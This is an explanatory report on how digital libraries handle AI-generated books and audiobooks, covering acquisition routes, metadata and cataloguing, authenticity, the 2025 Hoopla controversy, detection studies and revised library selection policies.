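# Generative AI and Digital Library Collections: Copyright, Provenance and Unverified Content

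## How digital libraries choose, describe and vouch for what they hold

A digital library collection is everything a library or repository offers online, from e-books and audiobooks to research papers, scanned newspapers and captured web pages, together with the records used to find them. Public libraries lend novels through phone apps, universities license journals, national libraries keep a country's published output, and repositories such as arXiv host papers that researchers upload themselves. Readers trust these institutions. The records manager Julia Kastenhofer points out in *The logic of archival authenticity* that users who consider an archive trustworthy tend to assume everything in it is authentic, although archivists mostly presume authenticity rather than test it.

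Generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound on request, weakens that presumption because one person can use it to produce a plausible book in an afternoon. Whether anyone looks at the book before a reader borrows it depends largely on how it entered the collection, which can happen in five main ways.

### Five ways into a collection

In title-by-title selection, the method most people imagine, librarians choose each item under a written policy approved by the library's governing board. The sample criteria for public libraries in the American Library Association's *Selection Criteria* include the author's competence and reputation, attention from critics, cost and requests from patrons, and an item need not meet all of them. One large library system reported in a training session on WebJunction, a learning site for library staff, that it had over 100 librarians who select,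 with central staff ordering the new titles and the whole digital collection. Selectors cannot read everything they buy, so they rely on reviews, which are the principal tool for staff at Evanston, Illinois, according to the Evanston Public Library's *Materials Selection Policy*. If a book has no reviews, as most self-published books do not, a selector has to examine it directly or pass it over.

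Other libraries offer a vendor's whole catalogue. Kent District Library in Michigan uses both methods, as its staff explain in *Can You Spot an AI-Generated Book?*. For the app Libby, they choose the books and pay for digital copies. For Hoopla, a pay-per-use service, the company maintains the collection from whatever publishers will license, and the library pays for each loan. Such platforms often get their e-books from an aggregator, a company that gathers them from many publishers and self-publishing authors. The librarians have chosen only the vendor, so any check on a particular title was made earlier in the supply chain or not at all. This also happens in academic libraries. Selena Chau's *Unexpected AI in the Collections* (2025) describes how an e-book of AI-written summaries from a global academic publisher appeared in the University of California's catalogue without any librarian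 having selected it or known it was coming.

Many countries have legal deposit laws, which require publishers to give copies of what they publish to a national library. The library keeps good and bad works alike, rather than selecting among them, because a future historian may want either. Staff check that the copy has arrived, that the file opens and that it matches its description, but they don't check whether the contents are true.

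Repositories take papers and data directly from authors, who also supply the title, abstract and list of contributors. Moderators at arXiv check whether a submission is recognisably scholarly and in the right subject category. They do not carry out peer review, in which other specialists examine the methods and argument. A university repository may check little more than the depositor's affiliation and right to post the file.

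Finally, libraries make their own digital copies, by scanning and by harvesting the web. When they scan books or photographs, staff choose the originals, look for missing pages and sample the machine-read text for errors. Earlier librarians have usually vouched for the originals, but harvested web pages usually lack that earlier check. Curators pick starting addresses, a program called a crawler follows the links and copies what it finds, and somebody checks that the saved pages display properly, but nobody reads them all. The harvest also has gaps that the curators did not choose. Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues (2025) warn in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* that site owners who block crawlers to keep AI companies out may shut out web archives too.

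### What an ISBN, a metadata feed and a catalogue record assert

An ISBN, the 13-digit number on the back of a book, identifies the registrant (the publisher), title, edition and format but confers no legal or copyright protection, according to the International ISBN Agency's *What is an ISBN?*. It also doesn't show that any authority has reviewed the book. Self-publishing authors count as publishers and can apply for ISBNs. National agencies issue the numbers in blocks of 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, or up to a million for the very largest publishers, and publishers assign them to books. Beyond the publisher and the issuing agency, "each ISBN has no inherent meaning", according to Book Industry Communication's *Introduction to the International Standard Book Number (ISBN)* (2026).

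A computer can verify only the arithmetic from the digits of a 13-digit ISBN. It multiplies the first twelve digits alternately by 1 and 3, adds the results, and checks that the thirteenth digit brings the total to a multiple of ten. For 978-0-306-40615 the sum is 93, so the last digit must be 7. This check can catch a typing error, but it can't show whether the book's author exists.

Most of what a shopper or librarian sees on screen about a book comes from the publisher's metadata feed. Publishers usually send it in a format called ONIX, which attaches the title, author, author's biography, awards, reviews and jacket image to the ISBN. All of this is the publisher's own account of the book. Since 2023 that account can also credit AI contributors. EDItEUR, the body that maintains ONIX, issued advice that year on how to do so and urged publishers to be open with trading partners and readers,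 according to BookNet Canada's *Aspects of AI in ONIX* (2023). In 2026 EDItEUR added codes that let a publisher link to an outside scheme's certificate, or to its own declaration, that a work contains no AI-generated content. But some schemes allow a little AI in research or spell-checking, and some don't cover illustrations or AI-narrated audiobooks, according to BookNet Canada's *ONIX Codelist 74 released*. EDItEUR itself describes the codes as exploratory. If a publisher leaves the field empty, it may have used no AI or may have preferred not to mention it.

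The catalogue record is the library's own description of an item, usually in a format called MARC. Cataloguers record the item's title, length, subject and relationships, most importantly who wrote it. But they generally take the author's name from the item or the publisher's data and do not investigate whether that person wrote it.

Cataloguing rules have changed several times on who can count as an author. *Who wrote this??* (Hovde 2024) traces these changes through books said to be dictated by spirits. American rules of 1941 named the medium as author, the 1978 rules named the spirit, and rules from 2013 allowed any "real non-human entity". The current rules return to real people and organisations. In February 2024, the Program for Cooperative Cataloging, a network of libraries that share cataloguing standards, decided to treat AI models as software. If a book says it was "written by ChatGPT",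 the cataloguer copies that phrase into the description and lists ChatGPT as a "related work", not as the author. The Program updated this guidance in May 2026.

The rule only helps when the book carries a credit to copy. Hovde searched the University of Maryland's catalogue for about five minutes and found half a dozen titles made with some AI process, all of which declared it. For books that declare nothing, the Illinois consortium SHARE concedes in its *Member Comment Requested for the Proposed AI/ Computer-Generated Material Policy* that it can be hard to tell which works are AI-made.

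### Authenticity, reliability and provenance

A digital library might hold a pamphlet from the 1890s in which a medicine company falsely promises that its tonic cures tuberculosis. The company did print the pamphlet, the date is correct and the text is unaltered. The same library might also hold an accurate e-book about tuberculosis whose uploader invented the doctor named as its author.

The pamphlet is false but authentic, meaning that it is exactly what it claims to be, so a historian of advertising can use it with confidence. A patient would be far better off with the e-book, which is accurate but inauthentic.

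Archivists have worked out this distinction with some care. For Luciana Duranti, in *Reliability and Authenticity*, a record is authentic when it is the document it claims to be, and reliable when it can stand for the facts it is about. Reliability, on Duranti's account, comes from how somebody made the record: whether it has all the parts it should have, such as a date and a signature, and whether a competent person produced it under a controlled procedure. Nothing done afterwards can add to it. An electronic seal on a carelessly written message yields an authenticated careless message. (The same limit applies to content credentials, the signed provenance data that some media files now carry.)

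For books, the equivalent of the controlled procedure used for office records would be the author's expertise plus editing, fact-checking or peer review. By that standard the e-book is not reliable either. It happens to be right, but nobody competent has vouched for it and a reader cannot tell it from a wrong one. Kastenhofer notes that the international standard on records management instead treats a reliable record as one whose statements are accurate, and doubts that an archivist could ever check this.

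Forgeries with accurate contents are an old problem. According to Kastenhofer, medieval clergy sometimes held land through a real but unwritten grant, so they forged a backdated charter to record it.

Provenance is the record of who made an item, with what, and what has happened to it since. For the pamphlet, this might be a printer's imprint, a donor's letter and a conservator's note. For the e-book, it may be no more than an account name and an upload date. Provenance is the main evidence for authenticity. The information scientist Clifford Lynch, quoted in the Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry *authenticity*, observes that a test of authenticity can address a specific claim, such as whether X wrote this, but not the open question of who did. A librarian may establish that Dr. Somebody does not exist and still not know whether a person or a model wrote the book.

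### Cheap to make, slow to check

These weaknesses predate AI. Libraries have always held books with invented authors and papers with bad data. They managed because length, fluent prose and a decent cover took enough effort to limit the number of such works, even though these qualities never proved that a work was reliable.

*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that generative tools dramatically lower the cost of producing text, images and synthetic datasets, and that in research this lets people hide poor practice or inflate their list of publications. A model can draft a catalogue record just as easily. Hovde cites two early figures on AI-assisted writing. Reuters reported about 200 books on Amazon in February 2023 that listed ChatGPT as author or co-author, and Andrew Gray, a librarian, put the number of papers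 from that year that a language model may have helped to write at up to 60,000. The Reuters figure leaves out books whose writers didn't disclose using ChatGPT. Gray inferred his from a jump in words that chatbots use unusually often, so it includes papers where a model only tidied the English.

Checking has not become easier nearly as quickly. Synthetic content often looks convincing and deliberate even when it contains serious errors, so identifying it takes time, and Noroozian and colleagues expect small communities with few fact-checkers to suffer most. They give no timings, but librarians' advice to one another suggests what is involved. In its training slides, SHARE (2026) tells staff to look for a missing author biography, an author who has published numerous books in a short time, repeated pictures, and a publisher with many titles and no web presence. Parkland Regional Library, a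 library system in Alberta, adds that AI-made books often lack a proper copyright page, index or acknowledgements. Someone has to open the book or search the web to check for each of these signs, and none is conclusive, since plenty of honest amateurs have no website and no index. If inspecting each book takes fifteen minutes, a librarian would need 25 hours to check a hundred new titles, which one uploader could generate in a week. Software designed to detect AI writing might shorten this, if it were accurate enough to rely on.

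### AI-generated and AI-assisted

A work is AI-generated if its text, images or sound came mainly from a generative model. It is AI-assisted if a person made it and used AI to edit, translate, check or polish it. Most works clearly fit one definition, but two books from Hovde's search do not.

In *Benny the Blue Whale*, the children's author Andy Stanton prompts ChatGPT to write a story and comments on the result at length. The catalogue record credits "Andy Stanton vs ChatGPT". ChatGPT produced a large share of the words, but the idea, prompts and commentary are Stanton's, and the book includes the machine's writing in order to discuss it. Counting words seems the wrong way to classify the book, although the term "mainly" suggests doing so.

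The record for the other book, *Divine Transplant*, credits the image generator Midjourney with the cover design and gives AI no other role. By the definition above, the book is not AI-generated. But MORE, a group of Wisconsin libraries with a shared catalogue, applies the term to content that AI has "wholly or partially created". Read literally, that includes a book in which AI made only the cover.

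Libraries also disagree about audiobooks. MORE asks its members to avoid AI-voiced editions of books by human authors, but presenters from Salt Lake County Library said in a WebJunction webinar that they would consider one if no human narration existed. Two libraries that both say they don't buy AI-generated material may therefore be excluding quite different things.

The same uncertainty about who made a work raises the copyright question of who, if anyone, owns a work made by a machine. The other copyright question is who may use a library's holdings to train AI models, and with whose permission.

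### Why libraries hesitate to exclude by type

The simplest response would be to refuse all AI-generated material, and some libraries come close to that. Many American librarians are reluctant to do so because of the Library Bill of Rights, the profession's statement of principle since 1939. Under it, libraries should not exclude materials "because of the origin, background, or views of those contributing to their creation" (quoted in the American Library Association's *Interpretations of the Library Bill of Rights*).

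Whether this protects machine-written books is debatable. The sentence is about people, and a language model has no background or views of the kind its drafters meant to protect. On that view, a library that declines chatbot novels silences nobody. But there is normally a person behind the book, who could be a first-time author working in a second language who leaned heavily on ChatGPT. A rule against machine-written books would exclude that person along with the uploader of a hundred fake health guides. In *Equity, Diversity, Inclusion, and Belonging*, the American Library Association also asks libraries to seek out small-press, independent and self-published work, on the grounds that mainstream publishers have underrepresented many authors. Self-publishing is also the easiest route for machine-written books to reach libraries, so a library that rejects all self-published work to keep them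 out loses those authors too.

Labels raise a similar but milder concern. The association opposes prejudicial labels, which steer readers away from a work. A note in the record identifying the program that produced the text seems like ordinary description. A warning sticker would be harder to defend, especially if the librarian was guessing that the text was AI-generated.

Librarians already judge material that has had no editor or reviewer item by item. Ridgefield Library accepts self-published books that meet its selection criteria, and Parkland suggests that quality checks for self-published books will often work for AI content too. A library using such checks can accept a good book made with AI and reject a badly written one by a person.

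The American Library Association's *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries*, the profession's newest, takes much the same position. American Libraries' *Council II* (2026) reports that the association's governing Council approved it on 28 June 2026, and the American Library Association (2026) calls it a living document that it will revise as law and technology change. Under the guidance, declining primarily AI-generated materials is a legitimate professional judgement when they fall short of local standards for quality, accuracy, originality, transparency or community relevance. The reason for refusal is therefore the item's failings, not the use of AI. This condition also assumes that a librarian has seen the item, which is seldom true when a library provides access to a vendor's entire catalogue.

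## AI-generated e-books on Hoopla and OverDrive

In early 2025, American public libraries were paying for and lending e-books that a chatbot seemed to have written. Emanuel Maiberg reported this on 4 February in 404 Media's *AI-Generated Slop Is Already In Your Public Library*. His examples came from Hoopla, where libraries take the whole catalogue. He found suspicious titles for most of the search terms he tried.

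### What 404 Media found

One was a cookbook for people with fatty liver disease by Magda Tangy, an author with no online presence. Her Amazon headshot showed a single, slightly deformed earring, and the detection company Reality Defender rated the picture 85% likely to be AI-generated. Maiberg found nothing dangerous in the book, which includes a disclaimer that its author and publisher are not experts. Bill Tarino, another author with little online presence, had published around 40 books in a year on subjects from Taylor Swift to home security. Hoopla offered his collection of Elon Musk trivia and a guide to making money on YouTube whose cover misspelled "monetization". It also had hundreds of titles from IRB Media, apparently all AI-written summaries of other people's books.

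Maiberg was guessing in most of these cases. He judged the cookbook by its stilted prose and its short summaries under bold subheadings, which are common in chatbot output but also appear in plenty of bad human writing. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) studied 863 low-star Amazon reviews and found that some reviewers use "AI-generated" just to mean generic or shallow, while others cite concrete evidence, such as an author who doesn't exist. Some of the evidence about Tangy and Tarino is concrete, but a human ghostwriter could still have written a book published under a fake author's name.

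The best-documented example is *The Unknown Guest*, a mystery novel by Rylie Dark, because its US Copyright Office entry mentions text generated by AI. However, this doesn't establish how much of the book AI generated. American Libraries' *Books by Bots* (2025) describes the entry for another book, the thriller *Fatal Choice*. According to that entry, an estimated 60% to 80% of the writing is original and human, and a person revised, rearranged or rewrote nearly all of the rest. If that is accurate, *Fatal Choice* is mainly human-written and doesn't count as AI-generated.

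Before generative AI, librarians were already using the term "vendor slurry" for the wider problem of low-quality self-published books and summaries that pad out e-book catalogues. Michael Blackwell, who directs a county library in Maryland, told 404 Media that he would vet each medical cookbook if he were choosing them, but that his library didn't have the resources to check Hoopla every week. Another librarian, speaking anonymously, wondered whether investigating authors was a good use of her time when customers might not care.

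None of the librarians Maiberg interviewed wanted to ban books just because AI had written them. Several were nervous about raising the subject because groups such as Moms for Liberty were campaigning to have books removed from libraries, and a complaint about Hoopla could look like part of that effort. Sarah Lamdan of the American Library Association asked that platforms let libraries select or omit AI material and that catalogues identify it clearly to readers.

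Hoopla had faced a similar complaint in February 2022, when two librarians' organisations, Library Futures and the Library Freedom Project, wrote to it and OverDrive about white nationalist and Holocaust-denial books. Hoopla removed the titles they had highlighted. Its chief executive, Jeff Jankowski, said the books came from a network of more than 18,000 publishers and had passed both human and automated screening. Hoopla had therefore been screening books for at least three years by the time Maiberg investigated.

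### From upload to invoice

A book like the fatty liver cookbook can reach a borrower without any librarian handling it. First, someone generates the text. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) notes that one online service offers a formatted, "human-level" book in under 30 minutes. The uploader then sends the file, cover and description to an aggregator. (*Libby will filter out AI content, kind of* (AInauten News, 2026) names Draft2Digital as an aggregator through which AI-heavy self-publishing can enter Libby.) The aggregator passes the book to Hoopla along with thousands of others. If the book passes Hoopla's screening, it appears in the app for every library that takes the full catalogue. When a patron searching for liver diets borrows it, Hoopla charges the library for one loan.

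Library staff choose each title they offer through OverDrive, the company behind Libby, but this helps only if they can judge a book's contents before choosing it. Sondra Eklund, who buys books for a Virginia library system, ordered a printed children's book about rabbits after seeing only its cover in a vendor's catalogue. The book included the claim that rabbits can make their own clothes, according to American Libraries. She couldn't return it because it was print-on-demand.

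Luca Bartlomiejczyk, a librarian in Connecticut, described patrons borrowing a summary of Kristin Hannah's novel *The Women* by mistake because the word "summary" is in tiny type. Hoopla's prices vary by title, and the only figure 404 Media gives is an example of a library that limits patrons to books costing it $5 per use. At that price, 200 mistaken loans of the summary in a year would cost a library $1,000.

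A library pays nothing for a summary that nobody borrows. Ten thousand junk titles that sit unused therefore cost less in fees than one convincing imitation of a bestseller that patrons do borrow, although they still clutter the search results. According to 404 Media, in early 2025 librarians could restrict what patrons borrowed on Hoopla only by setting a price limit. A lower limit would probably exclude expensive novels from major publishers before it excluded cheap self-published summaries.

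### Hoopla's response in February 2025

Six days after Maiberg's article, Ann Ford, a vice-president at Hoopla, told librarians by email that senior managers had come together to develop a plan. In a second email, on 14 February, Hoopla said it had revised its collection development policy and removed summary titles from all vendors, with some exceptions such as the publisher of CliffsNotes. It had also removed some publishers and authors whose work it considered poor, whether or not AI was involved. Libraries could ask their sales representative to exclude every title that a publisher had tagged as AI-generated.

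Maiberg then rechecked his examples. The cookbook was gone, as were most of IRB Media's summaries, though 404 Media could still find about a dozen. The Musk book still appeared in the catalogue, but patrons could no longer borrow it. Jennie Rose Halperin, the executive director of Library Futures, called Hoopla's statement "very light on details" and said it avoided accountability.

Some librarians had been complaining to Hoopla long before the 404 Media article. According to ReadersFirst's *404 Media on Hoopla's AI Generated Content*, the company had essentially told them that they could suppress any titles they specified. ReadersFirst, a coalition of libraries that campaigns on e-book access, wanted AI titles left out unless a library asked for them. Under Hoopla's arrangement, a library has to find a bad book before it can exclude it.

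Complaints continued after the clean-up. In April 2025, the Baldwin Public Library in Birmingham, Michigan, was still finding AI-generated books on Hoopla, according to *Public libraries confronted with influx of AI-generated audiobooks* (Genson, 2025).

### AI narrators are a separate question

In OverDrive's best-known case, Robin Bradford, who selects books for a public library in Washington, posted online in October 2024 that she had bought an AI-narrated audiobook. She had noticed only when a patron complained of a corrupted file. The listing gave the narrator as "Scarlett (synthesized voice)", and Bradford found more than 100 other audiobooks with the same narrator in her library's collection, all of them thrillers from one company, Lukeman Literary Management. Smart Bitches, Trashy Books' *AI Audiobook Narrators in OverDrive* was the first to cover the story.

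In this case the supplier had disclosed the narration, but a busy librarian missed it. The authorship was much harder to establish. The named authors had many titles, bare websites and almost no social media presence, and it took a search of copyright records to find mentions of AI-generated text. Noah Lukeman, the company's president, told American Libraries that writers have used pseudonyms for decades, that major publishers have embraced digital narration, and that only "a small portion" of his titles combined human and AI writing. Many of his company's more than 2,000 entries in the copyright database exclude AI-generated text from the copyright claim. That is hard to reconcile with "a small portion", although entries and titles may not match one to one.

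Whether an audiobook has a synthetic narrator is separate from whether its text is AI-generated or accurate, so the objections to synthetic narration are mostly about performance and pay. Ann Minner runs a Texas programme that supplies recorded books to people with disabilities, many of whom choose books by the kind of voice they like. In the Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *AI Narrators and AI-Generated Books Infiltrating Library Reading Apps*, she doubts that AI can match the nuance her patrons are used to and asks who pays the people whose voices were used to train it. But for a blind reader, a synthetic reading could be much better than no audiobook.

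AI narration also seems easier to label than AI-generated text, because publishers know whether they hired a narrator but may not know how an author produced a manuscript. The book wholesaler Baker & Taylor usually put "Digitally Narrated Using a Synthesized Voice" in the title, and Hoopla says it has made progress in getting some publishers to identify AI-narrated audiobooks.

### Declaring AI in a metadata feed

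A publisher can declare both kinds of AI involvement in its ONIX feed. An ONIX record lists each contributor with a code for the role: A01 for an author, A12 for an illustrator, B06 for a translator and E07 for an audiobook's reader. In place of a name, the publisher can enter a code for an unnamed contributor. Code 09 means AI, and other codes cover synthesised voices. A01 with 09 declares that a model wrote text for the book, and A12 with 09 declares that a model made pictures for it. The codes don't show how much of the text came from the model, so *Fatal Choice* and a novel written entirely by ChatGPT could carry the same ones.

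Hoopla has written that industry standards for AI metadata in e-books "currently do not exist". This is misleading as worded, because EDItEUR published advice on crediting AI in 2023. Hoopla's *Transparency by Design* states more precisely that the industry does not yet *require* standardised metadata on AI-generated books.

The declaration passes from author to aggregator to platform, and each company mostly relies on what it was given. The ONIX file includes no check on whether the declaration is true. Suppliers also differ on what must be declared. OverDrive asks publishers to identify content made with AI "assistance", which could include a human-written novel that a chatbot proofread. Amazon, as Reimers and Waldfogel explain, requires authors to disclose AI-generated text even if they have edited it heavily, but exempts AI-assisted work. It doesn't show customers the answer. An author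 selling an AI-assisted book through both companies could therefore truthfully declare AI use to OverDrive but not to Amazon.

Authors also have a reason not to disclose AI use, because a library that excludes all books tagged as AI by their publishers will still keep those whose publishers left the field blank. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,419 self-published novels and, using a detector, found a substantial amount of AI text in one in five. None of the novels carried a disclosure about whether they contained AI text, so a filter that relied on disclosure alone would have let them all through.

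### The platforms' rules in 2026

Hoopla used to rely on disclosure alone, but it says it now automatically diverts incoming books from aggregators to a review team before they enter the catalogue. Software flags titles for signs such as odd sentence structures, doubtful authors, abnormal page counts and inconsistent cover art, and trained staff look at every flagged title. Hoopla reports that in January 2026 its teams declined nearly 20,000 titles as AI-generated or low-quality and took on more than 75,000.

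Hoopla turned away about one in five titles if it counted the rejected ones separately from the 75,000, or more than one in four if the 75,000 includes them. Either way, its screening removes a substantial share. But these are the company's own numbers, and they don't show how many AI books it received, because "low-quality" also covers bad books by people. Nor do they show how many AI books got through, or how many honest authors Hoopla rejected by mistake.

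Librarians have more control over Hoopla's catalog than they did in early 2025. They can view or remove AI-generated books, AI-narrated audiobooks and summaries through a Collection Management Tool on the website of Midwest Tape, the company that provides Hoopla. The tool includes titles that Hoopla itself suspects as well as those that publishers have tagged. Libraries can also block particular publishers. The simplest option, a complete opt-out, still covers only titles that publishers have tagged.

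Under its policy, *Harnessing AI Responsibly*, OverDrive accepts titles made with AI tools, asks publishers to identify them, and lets librarians decide what to buy. *Libby Clarifies AI Policy, Faces Backlash For Including AI-Created Titles* (Somers, 2026) reports that the company faced an online backlash when it repeated this policy on the social network Bluesky in January 2026. The policy is easier to defend for OverDrive than it would be for Hoopla, because library staff have normally chosen the OverDrive books their library offers. That defense is weaker, however, because staff cannot count on knowing how a book was made.

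By the end of June 2026, OverDrive was preparing settings that would let Libby readers choose whether to see AI-generated content. The settings cover AI authorship, narration, translation and artwork, according to Roettgers in *How digital library app Libby prepares for the AI onslaught*. The company's new chief executive, Marc DeBevoise, told Roettgers that readers need to know how a title "was created". However, OverDrive does not plan to run its own AI detector, according to AInauten News's summary of a column in The Verge. If so, readers who switch AI books off will still see any that publishers failed to declare.

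The complaint was still circulating in October, when Hargadon (2026), in *10 Ways to Avoid AI Slop in Collections Development*, told librarians that many AI-generated items slip through vendor catalogues. However, he was advertising a webinar on the subject and gave no figures.

### How many new books contain AI text

No one has published a count of AI-written books on Hoopla or OverDrive. 404 Media thought it impossible to give an exact figure for Hoopla. A librarians' complaint quoted in Literary Hub's *Libraries are already contending with crappy, AI-generated books* put Hoopla's low-quality, unvetted items in the "tens of thousands", but that estimate wasn't limited to AI-written books. The existing measurements come from Amazon.

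Reimers and Waldfogel drew random samples of English-language e-books from every Amazon category and each month between 2020 and 2025, and weighted the results to match the number of books released. They ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of the titles through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and counted a book as containing AI if Pangram classified its preview as anything less than fully human. They report that the share of books containing AI was roughly zero through 2022, then rose to 30% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and a peak of more than 60% in 2025.

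The growth in new releases is a second reason to believe this. New releases rose from about 100,000 a month in early 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. If people kept writing 100,000 books a month and AI accounts for the rest, then about 67% of new books involve AI, which is close to what Pangram found. This calculation assumes that nothing else caused the growth. However, Pangram also flagged almost no books from before ChatGPT, which suggests that it rarely flags human writing in these previews.

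Chakrabarty and colleagues got a much lower figure by looking at different books. They sampled self-published genre fiction, such as romance and thrillers, released between January 2023 and March 2026, and left out titles with practically no sales. They ran the full text through Pangram, chapter by chapter. Pangram flagged more than a quarter of the text in 20% of the books, a smaller share in another 17%, and none in 63%.

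Requiring some sales probably explains much of the gap. In Reimers and Waldfogel's sample the AI books averaged about 6 customer ratings each and the human ones about 82, so a study that drops unsold books will drop a lot of AI. Both studies depend on the same detector, however, and Dibia warns that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how a text was produced. (The error rates of such software need a fuller treatment of their own.)

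Neither percentage can be assumed to hold for a library app, because many Kindle books are available only on Amazon. Reimers and Waldfogel found no surge in American ISBNs, which fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024, and concluded that the influx was largely confined to Amazon. That may be changing, since the number of self-published titles with ISBNs rose by 38.7% in 2025, to more than 3.5 million, according to figures cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues. They borrowed some of the books they tested from libraries through Libby and Hoopla, but don't report how many of those contained AI text.

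DeBevoise told Roettgers that most of Libby's more than six million titles predate modern language models, so the share of AI-generated books in the whole catalog must be well below the share among new titles. This is less reassuring for someone searching for a guide to recent software, since nearly all the relevant books will be new.

### Independent authors, and whether removal works

Hoopla's main argument for keeping aggregators is that they supply self-published books that libraries might not otherwise get. Citing the data company Bookstat, Hoopla says that independent authors accounted for nearly half of all e-books sold at retail in 2024, compared with 20% for the five biggest publishers. A library that refused all aggregator titles would miss a good deal of what people read. ReadersFirst, one of Hoopla's critics, agrees and considers independent and small-press books one of the best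 ways for libraries to offer quality at a sustainable price.

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) estimate in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* that AI-generated books made Amazon's customers modestly better off, because a few of the many new titles found readers. But Amazon shoppers can check ratings and sales ranks before deciding whether to spend their own money, while on Hoopla the library pays when a patron borrows a bad book.

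Removing suspect suppliers and summaries fixed part of the problem. Taking down the summaries was probably the most useful step, because it directly addressed the problem of patrons borrowing the wrong book, and Hoopla didn't have to prove who or what had written each summary. But it also removed any good summaries written by people, unless they came from an exempted publisher.

Removing named authors is less promising because one person can publish under many names. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a writer known as Coral Hart, who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in one year. A platform that banned one of those names would still have to find the other 20, and Hart could invent more. Screening every incoming book from aggregators, as Hoopla now does, is better because it doesn't depend on recognising the name.

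Lamdan asked for a way to omit AI material and for clear labels for readers. Hoopla has largely met the first request, at least for books that it or the publisher has identified as AI-generated. It has done less about labels. Hoopla says it identifies AI-generated books on the Midwest Tape site, where librarians manage the collection, but doesn't mention a label that patrons would see in the app.

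Outsiders can't yet tell how well the screening works. Someone could find out fairly inexpensively by randomly sampling a few hundred recent titles from the live catalogue, checking the authors and running the full texts through a detector. Hoopla could also publish how often its reviewers reverse a rejection when an author appeals. Until one of these happens, a library deciding whether to keep the full catalogue must rely mainly on the company's word and complaints from its own patrons.

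## How public and university libraries rewrote their selection rules

Libraries that choose their own titles can set their own rules on AI. Chau noted in August 2025 that several public libraries already mentioned AI-generated content in their collection policies. These rules range from a ban on buying it to a promise not to count the use of AI against a book. Salt Lake County Library in Utah has described in unusual detail how it arrived at its rule, including what went badly.

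### Salt Lake County's three questions

In early 2024, staff at the library began seeing audiobooks on OverDrive with narrators such as "Digital Voice Mike", and bought some of these titles. A few AI-made print books also entered the collection. Some colleagues said the library shouldn't carry any of this material, and three librarians formed a working group. They described the group's work in a webinar in January 2026.

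*Generative AI and Collection Development Policies*, by Jacobs, Huggard and Wegner, reports that the group asked whether the collection policy needed a statement about AI-generated materials, whether selectors needed guidelines beyond that policy, and whether they needed training. The group answered yes to all three. It found plenty of advice on using AI in a library's daily work but very little on buying AI-made books, apart from a half-hour video by a community college librarian.

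The group also decided that the library's existing selection criteria already covered AI-generated materials, but it still wanted a statement, partly to show the public and the library's leaders that staff had considered the matter. The proposed wording allows the library to add materials created "either partially or wholly, with or by Artificial Intelligence" if they meet the usual criteria. AI content would get "increased scrutiny" for quality and accuracy, and the catalogue record would identify it when possible. Another library, MCDL, has almost the same opening sentence in its policy, *Collection Materials and Selection*.

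WebJunction's *Considering AI in your collection policy*, a summary of the webinar, reports that the library "updated its policy", but the presenters still described the statement as proposed. It had to pass several committees, the lawyers and the library board, which can take a year or more.

The guidelines for selectors are more specific. The library is more likely to buy experimental works in which AI is part of the story or process, translations whose quality somebody can verify, and books with good AI-generated images. It also counts disclosure in a book's favour. It is less likely to buy an AI-made book if a person has written a similar book that is at least as good, or if it is an informational book with inaccuracies. However, the presenters would tolerate questionable facts in some genres, such as self-help and politics, because they already do so in books written by people.

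The library owns the AI-assisted novel *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*, which won a prize in Japan. Its author said ChatGPT wrote about 5% of it, in passages where characters talk to an AI. The library withdrew a picture book about Chinese New Year that had a page headed "The Mystery of Snake Day", a two-headed snake hanging from a tree and a hand with an extra finger.

Staff also asked about *A Day at the Beach: What Could Go Wrong?*, a book with awkward wording and odd perspective in its pictures. The group found a detailed author biography, active social media and a credited illustrator, and nothing indicating AI use. The book was still in the collection in January 2026, and the presenters said that looking AI-generated isn't enough to rule a book out.

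### The cancelled training

The group planned compulsory training for all of the library's roughly 100 selectors. It scheduled the first session, then cancelled it after committee members and other staff raised concerns about the content and tone.

Jacobs and colleagues describe the feedback as very mixed. Some staff felt strongly that the library should exclude all AI-generated material, which they expected to replace human work. Others wanted no extra standards at all. Some thought that identifying AI content was too much work, and some found the overall tone too negative. The presenters blamed part of the trouble on their own planning, since firm deadlines for comments would have revealed the objections earlier.

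They advise trainers to avoid comparing AI titles with human-created ones and to judge each item against the policy instead. This tip is hard to reconcile with their guideline about similar human-written books, which a selector can't follow without making that comparison.

### A ban, a permissive rule and two in between

Jasper-Dubois County Public Library in Indiana, whose policy Jacobs and colleagues quote, doesn't buy or accept as donations books "primarily generated, authored, or written by artificial intelligence". Its stated aim is a collection that reflects human creativity, knowledge and expertise. Richmond Hill Public Library in Canada, by contrast, won't reject materials "based solely on the work being generated by AI", and it tries to identify them in its catalogue. OWWL Library System's *Catalog Policy* similarly tells member libraries to evaluate AI-generated material by the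 same standards as everything else.

MORE, the Wisconsin consortium, revised its recommended standards on 26 February 2026. It says members should make "every reasonable effort" to avoid buying AI-generated content, citing respect for the intellectual property of human authors. A library that inadvertently buys an AI-generated item may keep it if the item meets the library's selection criteria and the catalogue record identifies it as AI-generated. AI-assisted works face the same requirements as any other book and need no note.

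Under *AI in Library Collections*, a guide from the Wisconsin library organisation IFLS, librarians report books they suspect contain AI-generated content to the IFLS help desk. Staff there investigate and may make a recommendation to the library that owns the book. If they think it probably contains AI-generated content and the library keeps it, they mark the content as suspected in the record. The guide conflicts with MORE's standards on one point, listing a human-written audiobook with an AI narrator as AI-assisted, while MORE tells libraries to avoid such recordings.

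The North Olympic Library System, in Washington State, has also added AI to its policy. Sarah Morrison, who selects its digital books, explained why in the state library association's journal. According to Readers First's *eBooks, Collection Development Policies & AI*, her article discusses the ethics of compensating authors when AI companies train models on pirated copies of their books, how good a book can be without an author's authenticity and intentions, and the difficulty of writing a rule for a technology that may change a great deal. The concern about compensation would apply even to an excellent AI-written book.

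These policies have limited reach in digital collections. NOLS's *Customer Comments November 2025* (2025) tells a patron that the North Olympic system has no input on Hoopla's titles. Its librarians follow their policy when they buy for Libby, but other Washington libraries also buy for that shared collection. In Wisconsin, when someone reports a suspicious e-book in the state's shared Libby collection, IFLS likewise follows the policy of the body that runs the collection.

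### Three books under four rules

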